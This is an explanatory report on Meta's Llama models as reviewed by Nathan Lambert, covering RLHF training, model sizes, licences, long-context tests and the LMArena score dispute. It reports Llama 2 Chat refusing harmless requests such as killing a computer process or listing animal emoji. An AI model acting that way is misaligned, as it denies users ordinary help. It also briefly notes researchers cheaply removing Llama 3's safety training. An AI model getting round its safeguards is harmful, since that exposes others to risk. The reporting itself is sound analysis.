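# Nathan Lambert on Meta's Llama Strategy and the Llama 4 Release

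## Who is Nathan Lambert, and what did Llama 2 and Llama 3 give open research?

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, began publishing in February 2023. Meta let outsiders download Llama and run it on their own machines, while OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are available only through those companies' own services. Few university groups or small companies could afford to train a model of Llama's quality from scratch, so many built on Llama instead. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, reviewed the major releases in his newsletter, Interconnects, as they came out. He welcomed Llama 2 and Llama 3 as material for research, with reservations, but sharply criticized Llama 4 when it appeared in April 2025.

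Lambert earned his doctorate at Berkeley and in May 2022 joined Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models. He was working there on training models from human preferences when Llama 2 came out in July 2023. Hugging Face was helping Meta with the launch, so he saw the details early, as he said that week on Latent Space's podcast episode *Llama 2*. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, where he led part of the work on the open Olmo models. He left in June 2026 and described those years in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. According to the Interconnects newsletter's description page, *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, he now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for the open science of advanced AI, and has done paid advisory work for two companies, Mercor and Arcee AI, since June 2026.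 Lambert has a stake in the subject because he builds open models and campaigns for them, and he used Llama in his own projects while also competing with it.

His arguments about Llama depend on the distinction between open-weight and open-source models, which Meta's marketing tends to blur. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers set during training. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) defined an open-weight model as one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. He kept "open source" for models whose makers also publish the training data and code, so that others can repeat or study the whole process. Meta has never released Llama's training data, so the lecture lists LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as open weights that researchers used, separately from fully open families such as Olmo.

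Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Llama 2 mattered most to Lambert for this second stage, about which the companies with the best chatbots published little in 2023.

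### Llama 2 and the RLHF recipe

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. It held back a 34-billion-parameter version that had done worse on safety. Meta trained the models on 2 trillion tokens of text, 40% more than it used for the first LLaMA. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Llama 2 was the first open model to convince him it was on ChatGPT's level, except in coding. Most of his post covered Meta's technical paper and its account of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to score well with that model.

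Meta began with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the base model imitates example conversations. It left out millions of examples from public datasets, because many lacked quality or variety, and used 27,540 that its own contractors had written. Staff then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the human ones. More human-written examples would have helped little, so Meta shifted its effort to comparisons.

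Annotators compared two answers at a time, chose one, and rated their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta drew the answers from different versions of the model, at different settings of randomness, so that the pairs would differ in useful ways. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches. Lambert, who had been stressing the need for this in his own writing, explained why. A reward model (the model that predicts preferences) is reliable only on answers similar to those it has seen. As the chatbot improves, its answers become less like those in the old comparisons, so without fresh ones it is trained on scores that are no longer very reliable.

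Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A single score would have had to reconcile goals that pull apart, since a flat refusal to answer a dangerous question is safe and unhelpful at once, a conflict that Anthropic's researchers had already described. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, the training loss was

−log σ(R(c) − R(r) − m)

where R is the score the reward model assigns, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and m is a margin. Training widens the gap between the two scores. Meta set the margin larger where the annotator had expressed a stronger preference, so clear cases had to end up further apart than close ones.

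The resulting reward models agreed with the annotators on about 65 to 70% of pairs, which Lambert considered normal for the field. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 80–90% on pairs where annotators had marked one response "significantly better". Much of the error is presumably on pairs where people disagree. Meta's reward models also did better than GPT-4 used as a judge. The public reward models in the comparison, which other groups had built from open data, did worse than GPT-4. Lambert remarked, though, that open researchers did not rate one of them, from the Open Assistant project, very highly.

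Meta used these scores to improve the chatbot over five versions. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the chatbot trains on that answer as if a person had written it. For the last version, Meta added PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, in steps small enough to keep training stable. Rejection sampling explores more answers per prompt, while PPO updates the model more often. The final difference was modest, with PPO slightly ahead in some evaluations.

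Lambert thought the Llama 2 paper was the first to say explicitly that RLHF raises the limit on what a model can do. Other groups had tended to present it as a matter of style or safety. Meta reasoned that a model which only imitates human answers can write no better than its best annotators, but people can recognise better answers than they could write themselves. The evidence was less clear than the argument, because one of Meta's main plots measured progress with its own reward model, the kind of score that the training was designed to raise. Meta also used GPT-4 as an outside judge and paid human raters, and it warned that human ratings are noisy.

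Lambert's post gives inconsistent estimates of what the preference data cost. In a correction at the top, he explains that his first estimate was off by a factor of two because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons. The summary below it still gives about $25 million, and further down "$20million" appears next to "$8million+". He calculated these figures by multiplying the size of the dataset by what he took to be market rates; none came from Meta. A similar calculation in his Llama 3 post the next year came to about $10 million. The order of magnitude was enough to support his practical conclusion that a team of one to three could release a good instruction-following model, but RLHF of this kind needed at least six to ten people, plus contracts with annotation firms.

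Lambert also complained that Meta released neither the reward models nor the preference data, and that it described its pretraining text only as "publicly available online sources". Outsiders could use the finished chat model but couldn't inspect the reward scores used to train it. Meta had written that reward-model accuracy was among the best predictors of the final chatbot's quality, which made Lambert "even more annoyed" that nobody was publishing a strong reward model. At Ai2, he later built RewardBench, by his account the first evaluation of reward models.

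The chat model also refused too much. On the Latent Space episode, co-host Alessio Fanelli described a user who asked how to kill a process (a running program) and was lectured about not killing things. The developer Simon Willison had asked for all the animal emoji, and the model told him that this would be disrespectful. In his first post, Lambert had called safety by far the biggest improvement over other open models. Within days he subtitled a follow-up "too much RLHF", and by the following April he was referring to "Llama 2 Chat's brief refusal disaster". The base models did not have this problem, so anyone unhappy with Meta's post-training could do their own. Ai2 did so with Tülu 2 in November 2023. Lambert credits it as the first public success at the 70-billion-parameter scale with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward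 model.

### Why a small model got 15 trillion tokens

In April 2024 Meta followed with Llama 3, releasing models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The "Chinchilla optimal" amount for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 200 billion tokens, according to Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), so Meta trained the smaller model on about 75 times that amount.

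The Chinchilla rule comes from DeepMind researchers who studied in 2022 how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and under the rule the two should increase together. If Meta had followed it with the compute it used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it would have trained a model almost nine times larger (the square root of 75), with about 70 billion parameters, on some 1.7 trillion tokens. Llama 2's largest version was close to that, so Meta used about as much compute on its smallest Llama 3 as on its biggest Llama 2.

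This looks wasteful for the trainer, and Meta acknowledged that a larger model could reach the same quality with less training compute. But the rule covers only training compute, while people who download a model need memory to hold it and computation to produce each word of output. Both depend on the number of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140. The smaller one fits on a good graphics card or, if compressed, on an ordinary laptop. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, Willison expected the updated 8-billion-parameter model, released in July, to run comfortably on a range of consumer hardware. He had already run a 70-billion-parameter model on a 64-gigabyte Apple machine.

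Lambert concluded that Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was probably the best available for people running models locally. He was less impressed with the engineering. When he plotted scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against training compute, Llama 3 fell roughly in line with other open models. "It just seems like Meta has more compute," he wrote. He also noticed that the small model's training data ended in March 2023, over a year before release, and expected competitors to overtake it soon.

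Lambert had less to report about post-training this time, because Meta published a blog post in April and left the full paper for later. Meta had added DPO to the Llama 2 methods and used more than 10 million human-annotated examples, and it attributed some of the largest gains to careful data cleaning. It also used Llama 2 to label text for the classifiers that selected Llama 3's training data.

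### What the 405-billion-parameter model opened up

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, with new versions of the two smaller models and one with 405 billion parameters. In Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model*, Lambert placed the largest "directly in the ballpark" of GPT-4o and Claude 3, then among the leading closed models. He relied mainly on the benchmark table in Meta's announcement, where the 405B model beat many of those closed models. He wrote that this was the first launch of an open model where comparisons with the best closed ones looked reasonable.

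A company's own table is weak evidence for a ranking, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI releases closely and worries about where they lead, was less impressed. Writing as thezvi in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, he found Meta's choice of benchmarks odd and some of its comparisons selective. GPT-4o clearly beat Meta's model in the company's own tests with human raters, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not, and the early users he heard from ranked the model behind both. These results are consistent with "in the ballpark", but not with the claim by Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, that the model performed on par with the best closed models.

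Few people could run a model of that size at home. Meta published a compressed version at one byte per parameter, about 405 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. Many companies and university clusters could run that version, and Lambert was interested in what they could do with it. One use is distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A researcher collects prompts, has the large model answer them, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the small model on the rest. A researcher who has the weights can also record the probability the large model gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the finished text. More broadly, researchers can have a model write training material, known as synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems or variations on scarce examples.

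Researchers had already been training models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Lambert called this situation "legal purgatory". Llama 3's licence had allowed training on its outputs only to improve other Llama models. Meta dropped that limit with Llama 3.1 but kept conditions on naming. Lambert expected synthetic data from the 405B model to cost most labs much less than data from a commercial service. He also expected the 8B and 70B models to become the standard starting point for academic work. Mowshowitz, who disagreed with Lambert on much else, also thought the 405B would mainly be used to train other models.

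Lambert's own research best shows the value of Meta's base weights, though his involvement calls for some caution. In the summer of 2024 he gathered colleagues at Ai2 for a project that he later said aimed to beat Llama 3's post-training, starting from Meta's own base model. If two teams start from identical weights, any difference between the finished assistants comes from post-training. An outside group can run that comparison only when a company publishes the base model alongside the chat version. The result, Tülu 3, came out in November 2024. In an interview that month, *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, the Cognitive Revolution podcast described it as matching Meta's post-training and put the team at 10 to 15 people. Lambert's release post, *Tülu 3*, puts Meta's post-training staff at about 200. In the post, he also complained that open researchers had relied for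 too long on one preference dataset of only 60,000 samples.

The team also coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a technique that became central to later models. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can check whether the model got it right, so no reward model is needed to predict what a person would prefer. In November 2026, Lambert (2026) looked back on the field's standard recipes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* and named Llama 3 and Tülu 3 as the examples for 2024.

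### The safety case for openness, and a reply

Anyone who can retrain a model can also retrain it to do harm. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay with Llama 3.1 arguing that open release was still the safer course. Lambert thought the essay oversold Meta's role but agreed with most of its reasoning on risk. He argued that if models at or near the state of the art are public, far more scientists and regulators can see what they are capable of, and society can "move fast if emerging threats appear". Until someone can measure near-catastrophic risks from AI models, he added, crippling open development in the United States "will cause far more harm" than leaving it alone. He believed that openness had underpinned American leadership in technology, and he quoted with approval Zuckerberg's view that China would steal the models even if they were closed.

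Mowshowitz was answering Zuckerberg, not Lambert. He put the chance that the 405B model was safe enough above 99% and thought that, national security aside, its release was good for the world. He objected to open weights as a policy, because he thought its advocates assume AI will remain a tool under human control and so never consider what happens if much more capable models do not. Zuckerberg's essay compared Llama to Linux, the open-source operating system, which becomes more secure as more people inspect it. Mowshowitz replied that Linux users want a secure system and are mostly the ones hurt by its flaws. Someone running a powerful AI, however, may want it unsafe or accept a risk that falls on others, and no one can recall the weights once they are released.

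Mowshowitz gave a concrete reason to doubt that measurement would come in time. Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 gave meaningful help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and found no significant effect. He objected that such a test shows little unless the testers have a version without safeguards, because attackers will have one. He quoted Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, whose group had stripped the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes, for fifty cents. The experiment partly supports both sides. Palisade could run and publish it because the weights were open, which is how Lambert says openness should work. It also showed that Meta's safeguards would do little to restrain anyone who wanted to remove them.

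Mowshowitz cited the researcher Lennart Heim on the theft of model weights. Heim pointed out that publishing weights gives them to everyone, not just to a thief, and that files of several hundred gigabytes are easier to guard than ideas or code.

Not all of this criticism applies to Lambert. He defended releasing current models "for now". Mowshowitz could not find that limit in Zuckerberg's essay, and wrote that he would have accepted the release as a net good if Zuckerberg had set a limit for later models. But Lambert singled out Zuckerberg's handling of "unintentional harms" for praise, while Mowshowitz found that part the emptiest. Lambert also named no capability at which he would want releases to stop. His argument depends on the warning coming from a model that is still harmless enough to publish. If the first clear measurement of a catastrophic risk comes from a model whose weights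 are already on thousands of hard drives, a fast response will not reverse the release.

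## What did Lambert find wrong with the design and licence of Llama 4?

On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, and both use 17 billion per token. Behemoth was to have about 2 trillion, with 288 billion used per token. Meta was still training Behemoth, used it as a teacher for the smaller models, and dropped it before release, as Glenn Lockwood records in his notes. Lambert published his review, Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), two days after the launch and asked in the title whether Meta had pushed "the panic button". He wrote that Llama 2 and Llama 3 had each been among the top few events in AI of their year, while Llama 4 "feels entirely lost".

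Lambert found a Saturday release "utterly bizarre" for one of the company's biggest products. Most people had expected Llama 4 at LlamaCon, Meta's developer event on 29 April, and a change in Meta's public code suggested that the company had planned the launch for Monday 7 April and then moved it to an earlier date. Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote that Monday that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready. His statement, reproduced in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025), does not explain why Meta could not wait two days.

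Lambert also thought Meta had become too slow. Llama 2 came about five months after the first LLaMA, Llama 3 nine months after that, and Llama 4 almost twelve months later, and expectations grew with the wait. These gaps count only major versions. Meta also released Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between July and December 2024, so Llama 4 came just four months after the last of them. Lambert discounted the last two, calling 3.2 a "very underperforming vision release" and 3.3 largely a minor update.

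### Why the open standard needs many sizes

Lambert's main argument was about who can use the models. He uses "open standard" to mean the family of models that researchers and developers build on by default. He argued that such a family has to come in many sizes and work reasonably well in many settings, but doesn't have to include the best model. In April 2025 he thought Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came closest, with models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. This range lets a student debug an experiment on a laptop with the smallest model, then repeat it on a mid-sized one to see whether the effect grows or fades with size. A company can pick the largest model that fits on its machines.

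Earlier Llama models had nearly the same architecture at each size, but Lambert thought the Llama 4 models were built for quite different purposes. He compared Scout to Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash, Maverick to DeepSeek V3, and Behemoth, more tentatively, to Claude Opus. It is hard to study the effect of size by comparing Scout and Maverick, because they differ in the number of experts and in training data (about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick) as well as in total parameters.

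Lambert asked why Meta was designing models like the other big labs when its audience was open-source developers and businesses. Companies that sell access to a model choose sizes to suit their own servers. A provider answering thousands of people at once loads the model into memory once for all of them, so it cares a great deal about how much computation each token takes. Someone running a model alone needs the same memory for a single user. Lambert added that Meta would have faced far less competition in supplying a good family of model sizes than in the market it had entered, where it had to compete with DeepSeek.

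Part of the answer is that Meta is also a large provider. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that, from launch day, Llama 4 would run the company's assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, where Meta pays for every token. Lambert came close to this explanation near the end of his review, where he wrote that Meta's AI work still seemed to be about its own platforms, "not about truly supporting open". The design may have suited Meta and still been wrong for the people who had made Llama popular.

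Lambert had hobbyists and academics in mind. Hobbyists, who had named the Reddit community LocalLlama after the models they ran at home, were unhappy with Llama 4. Academics wanted a range of model sizes for research. Both groups are short of graphics processors and especially memory.

### How 17 billion parameters can need 200 gigabytes

Llama 4 is Meta's first model family with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) architecture. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. An MoE model divides some of its layers into parallel blocks called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Meta explained that in Maverick, these layers have 128 such experts plus a shared one, and each token goes through the shared expert and one of the 128. The next token may go through a different expert, so all 400 billion parameters have to stay in memory even though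 each token uses only 17 billion of them.

This saves a lot of computation. When training compute is estimated as parameters times tokens, only the parameters in use count. For Maverick that is 17 billion times 22 trillion, about a third of the figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, leaving aside what Meta spent on Behemoth. Lambert listed the saving among the release's technical advances. It does nothing for the user's memory, though. Users can compress each parameter from 16 bits to 4, or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. The weights alone then need:

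| Model | Parameters used per token | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1 GB | 0.25 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 144 GB | 36 GB |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 218 GB | 55 GB |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 800 GB | 200 GB |

Meta advertised that Scout fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. It fits only "with Int4 quantization", meaning 4 bits per parameter, a condition that Meta's announcement omits from the summary at the top and mentions further down. At 8 bits per parameter, Scout would need 109 gigabytes. Willison passed on measurements from a user who ran the 4-bit version on a Mac, where it took up about 61 gigabytes. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so even two are not enough.

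The Mac figures also weaken Lambert's criticism somewhat. Some Macs have a lot of memory but comparatively modest computing power, which suits an MoE model well. The 4-bit Scout produced about 47 tokens a second on the Mac, so a hobbyist with 96 gigabytes of memory could use it comfortably. But fewer people own such a machine than own a laptop that can run an 8-billion-parameter model, and academics who want to retrain a model need several times as much memory as they would to run it.

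Willison hoped that smaller versions would follow, as they had with Llama 3, whose 1- and 3-billion-parameter models ran on his phone. A January 2026 technical survey, *The Llama 4 Herd*, still listed Scout and Maverick as the family's open-weight releases.

### The 10-million-token claim

Scout's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is 10 million tokens, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3. Lambert objected that Meta had released no evaluation of it beyond a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides an out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. He wrote that researchers see this test as necessary but not sufficient, and he named two newer tests, RULER and NoLiMa. A model can pass a needle-in-a-haystack test by matching words in the question to the same words in the text, without connecting distant passages or following how a situation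 changes.

He overlooked another result, Meta's measurement of how well Scout predicted successive tokens over 10 million tokens of code. This is some evidence that the model does not break down at that length. But a model can often predict a line of code from the few lines above it, so good predictions don't prove that it is using anything much earlier in the code.

Meta had trained Scout on stretches of 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the advertised context window, and relied on the model to generalise to longer inputs. Language models normally encode each token's position in the text, and they tend to perform badly at positions beyond those in their training. Meta left this encoding out of some of Scout's layers. It also rescaled the model's attention at run time to help it pick out relevant tokens among millions.

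Few people could try the full window anyway. The companies hosting Scout at launch capped it at 128,000 or 328,000 tokens. Willison found a possible reason in Meta's sample code, which gives a maximum of 1.4 million tokens on eight H100s at 16 bits. Meta's product page, *Llama 4*, advertises both that Scout fits on a single GPU and that it has a 10-million-token window. A user would struggle to get both at once, because the compressed weights leave only about 20 gigabytes of an H100 free for the text.

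Independent testers found problems at far shorter lengths. *NOLIMA* (2025) uses questions that share almost no words with the hidden sentence, so the model has to infer the connection. If the sentence places someone next to the Eiffel Tower, the question might be who has been to Paris. The paper defines a model's effective length as the longest text at which it keeps at least 85% of its score on very short ones. This was 1,000 tokens for Scout and 2,000 for Maverick. At 32,000 tokens, Scout answered 21.6% of the questions correctly and Maverick 24.5%.

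Fiction.live, a site for amateur writers, tests models on its users' stories. Epoch AI explains that the questions depend on the order of events and on what each character knows. The Decoder reported that with stories of 120,000 tokens, Scout scored 15.6% and Maverick 28.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. The test has only 36 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap to Gemini is far too wide to be due to chance.

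Those scores date from the period when some hosts were running Llama 4 badly. Roig (2026) ran the models directly on servers long after the launch, so bad hosting cannot explain the results in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* Roig generated documents from a database, so the right answers were known in advance, and included questions that the documents could not answer. Scout got 68% right with 32,000 tokens of documents, 50% with 128,000 and 46% with 200,000. Maverick got 87%, 64% and 62% at the same lengths. The best of the eleven models tested with 200,000 tokens, one of Alibaba's, got 83%. At that length, Scout made up an answer to about half of the unanswerable questions.

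Llama 4 did better in one respect in Roig's test than in Fiction.live's. The Decoder reported that Maverick had not improved on Llama 3.3 70B, but in Roig's test at 128,000 tokens Maverick beat that model by 64% to 38%. Meta had probably made progress on finding facts in long documents. But 200,000 tokens is a fiftieth of Scout's advertised window, and less than the length Meta trained it on. Lambert was right that the needle test had not established the claim. He still expected the long-context base models to be "extremely useful for research". These scores are compatible with that, because researchers can study why a model fails on long texts and try to train it to do better.

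### The licence from Llama 2 to Llama 4

Lambert also called the Llama 4 licence "onerous". Its oldest restriction has been in Meta's licences since the *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a model's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. A start-up that grows past the limit after the release can keep using the model. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a way to lock out rivals, at odds with the altruistic tone of Llama 2's launch.

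Llama 2's licence also forbade using the model's outputs to improve any other language model. Llama 3's licence kept the ban and added branding requirements. Anyone distributing a product built on the model had to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and anyone publishing a model derived from it had to start the new model's name with "Llama 3". Mitchell (2024) compared the Llama 3 and 3.1 licences line by line in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* and found that Meta dropped the ban in Llama 3.1 and shortened the required words to "Built with Llama" and "Llama".

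In 2024 Lambert welcomed the end of the ban, but he saw the naming rule as an attempt to absorb other people's work into Meta's brand. He called the licence "closer to freeware than open-source". At the time, he thought the rule hardly mattered to most companies because they would not publish their models. By April 2025 he was more worried about businesses, which he expected to be sensitive to the legal risk of running Llama on their own machines. The alternatives had also improved, and DeepSeek had just released its latest flagship under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that lets users do almost anything if they keep the copyright notice.

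The naming rule in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) applies to any published model trained on "any outputs" of Llama, with no minimum amount. A university that publishes a model trained partly on answers from five open models must start its name with "Llama", even if Llama wrote only a small share of them. If a second developer imposed the same rule, no name could satisfy both. Lambert slightly overstated the branding duty when he wrote that it covered everything made with Llama along the way and used commercially. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a model that was only trained on Llama's outputs needs the name but not the "Built with Llama" label.

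Meta has restricted its multimodal models (those that take images as well as text) in the European Union since Llama 3.2. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for "any multimodal models" from people who live in the EU and companies based there. Lambert understated this restriction by reading it as a ban on using vision there. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so a laboratory in Paris has no right to build on either, even for text alone. Its staff may use a finished product that contains Llama 4, and an American company may sell them one. Lambert did not blame only Meta, since many companies were struggling with side effects of the EU's AI Act.

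### How bad was the release?

Lambert did not think the models themselves were poor. He called their evaluation scores "solid" and credited Meta with good image input at launch. Llama 3 users had waited months for image input, and the version they got disappointed him. He found the released Maverick "quite smart", unlike the chattier, unreleased version that earned Meta its LMArena score. Other independent results ranged "from medium to bad and confusing", and he suspected that hosting problems caused the oddest ones.

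Meta gave the same explanation. Al-Dahle acknowledged reports of "mixed quality across different services" and expected the hosts to need several days to get their versions working properly. When Willison asked Scout to summarise a long online discussion through one host, it repeated fragments of sentences until it reached its limit of 20,000 tokens. Through another host, the same request produced a short but usable summary. Willison was unsure how much to blame the model for the early results.

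Mowshowitz was much harsher than Lambert. He had never seen such a negative reaction to a model release. He concluded that Meta was no longer among the leading laboratories and that its claims about its own models could not be trusted. He agreed with Lambert that the models were too big for ordinary graphics cards. Both disliked the licence, but Mowshowitz objected because Chinese companies would ignore its conditions while American ones had to obey them.

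*Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* (2025) was milder, arguing that a rushed and confusing launch had overshadowed an impressive set of models. It quoted Lambert at length, expected the hosts to fix their faults, and cautioned against reading too much into one release. The claim of a "triumph" rests mostly on Meta's own specifications and benchmark table, and later tests have not supported it on long context. The essay also did not address Lambert's complaint about the models' sizes, which would have applied even if the launch had gone smoothly.

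## What happened with Llama 4's leaderboard score?

Meta promoted Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models it released, with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The score ranked second, but it came from a different version of Maverick than the one people could download. Critics also accused Meta of training on test questions and, later in April 2025, of privately testing dozens of versions so that it could publish the best result. The evidence for these separate accusations differs a great deal.

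### How votes become a score

Researchers from Berkeley and a group called LMSYS launched the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. A visitor types in any request, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength π and sets the probability that A beats B at

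π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The software looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes together. It can rank two chatbots that have never met, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. LMArena reports the results on a scale like that of Elo, the chess rating system. With ratings R, the same probability becomes

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If one model is rated 1417 and another 1400, the 17-point lead makes the exponent −17/400, and the formula gives 0.524. Leaving ties aside, the higher-rated model should win about 52% of their comparisons. A lead of 100 points raises that to only 64%. Where models are rated close together, a slight voter preference for one model's answers can move it up several places.

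### The Maverick that Meta did not release

Meta disclosed the substitution, but not prominently. Its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 Herd*, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that a label described the tested model as optimised for conversation. Many users had already noticed that Llama 4 behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended settings.

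Lambert's reaction in Interconnects began with "Sneaky." He called the results "fake" and considered it "a major slight to Meta's community" that Meta had not released the model behind its main marketing push. He also didn't think the unreleased model was better than the released one. He found its character "juvenile" and blamed it for ruining the release's technical reputation, while he found the released version smart, with "a reasonable tone".

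"Fake" is too strong a word for the score if it suggests that Meta invented the votes. It is fairer if it means that developers couldn't rely on the score, since the Maverick model they could download was not the one that earned it.

LMArena responded to the complaints in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised to update its rules and test the released Maverick. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. That version's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard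 tests* (2025).

LMArena's style control setting is meant to remove the influence of length and formatting on the votes. With it on, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth. Either the setting removes only part of style's influence, or voters also liked something else about the answers.

By 12 April, the released Maverick ranked 32nd. AiNews reported that it trailed several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder warned against reading too much into the rank, because many of the gaps were marginal and the same table placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, the drop of thirty places shows that the advertised score had little to do with the model Meta released. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company often explores multiple variants, and described the experimental one as "a chat optimized version we experimented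 with that also performs well on LM Arena".

LMArena bears some of the blame. LMSYS (2024) had published a policy of listing only models available to others through open weights, a public API or a public service. By that wording, LMArena should not have ranked a version that Meta had not released.

### Did Meta train on the test questions?

The accusation of training on test questions was more serious. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training can repeat them, so its score doesn't show whether it can solve new problems. Al-Dahle, replying for Meta, said the accusation was "simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed the uneven results on the hosting problems.

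Independent results from that week do not settle the question. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, gave Maverick 49 points on a combined index, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind the latest DeepSeek V3. This shows that Maverick could score well when outsiders tested it, but the tests included public benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, on which a contaminated model would do well no matter who ran them. The firm revised its scores within days, after it began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Scout's index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, which suggests that the original grading method caused some of Scout's poor early scores.

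In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* presented this as confirmation that Meta had manipulated the benchmarks. LeCun's statement does confirm that Meta submitted different models, and it goes further than Meta's announcement, which mentioned a special version only for LMArena. If Meta used several versions, its table of results did not describe any one model that a developer could run.

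LeCun's words do not support the contamination charge. Choosing the version that does best on each test is misleading, but it doesn't require training on the answers. He also didn't say which other benchmarks he meant. He was well placed to know what happened, but he was leaving to found his own company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported that he also painted a grim picture of Meta's AI work in general. There is still no good public evidence for the accusation that Al-Dahle denied.

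### Twenty-seven private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared about three weeks after Lambert's review, combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing under code names, the researchers collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model consistently gave the same company's name, they attributed the model to that company.

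Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models in March, just before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google over the three months. Another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image input brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. They acknowledge that some attributions may be wrong, because models can misidentify themselves, and that the period they studied happened to coincide with Meta's launch. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models. One worked at Ai2, Lambert's employer at the time.

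Private testing can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score depends partly on luck, in which visitors turned up and what they asked. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models and the luck in each score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average score will be about right, but the highest will on average be about 2σ above the true level. The gap is about 1.5σ with 10 models and 0.6σ with two.

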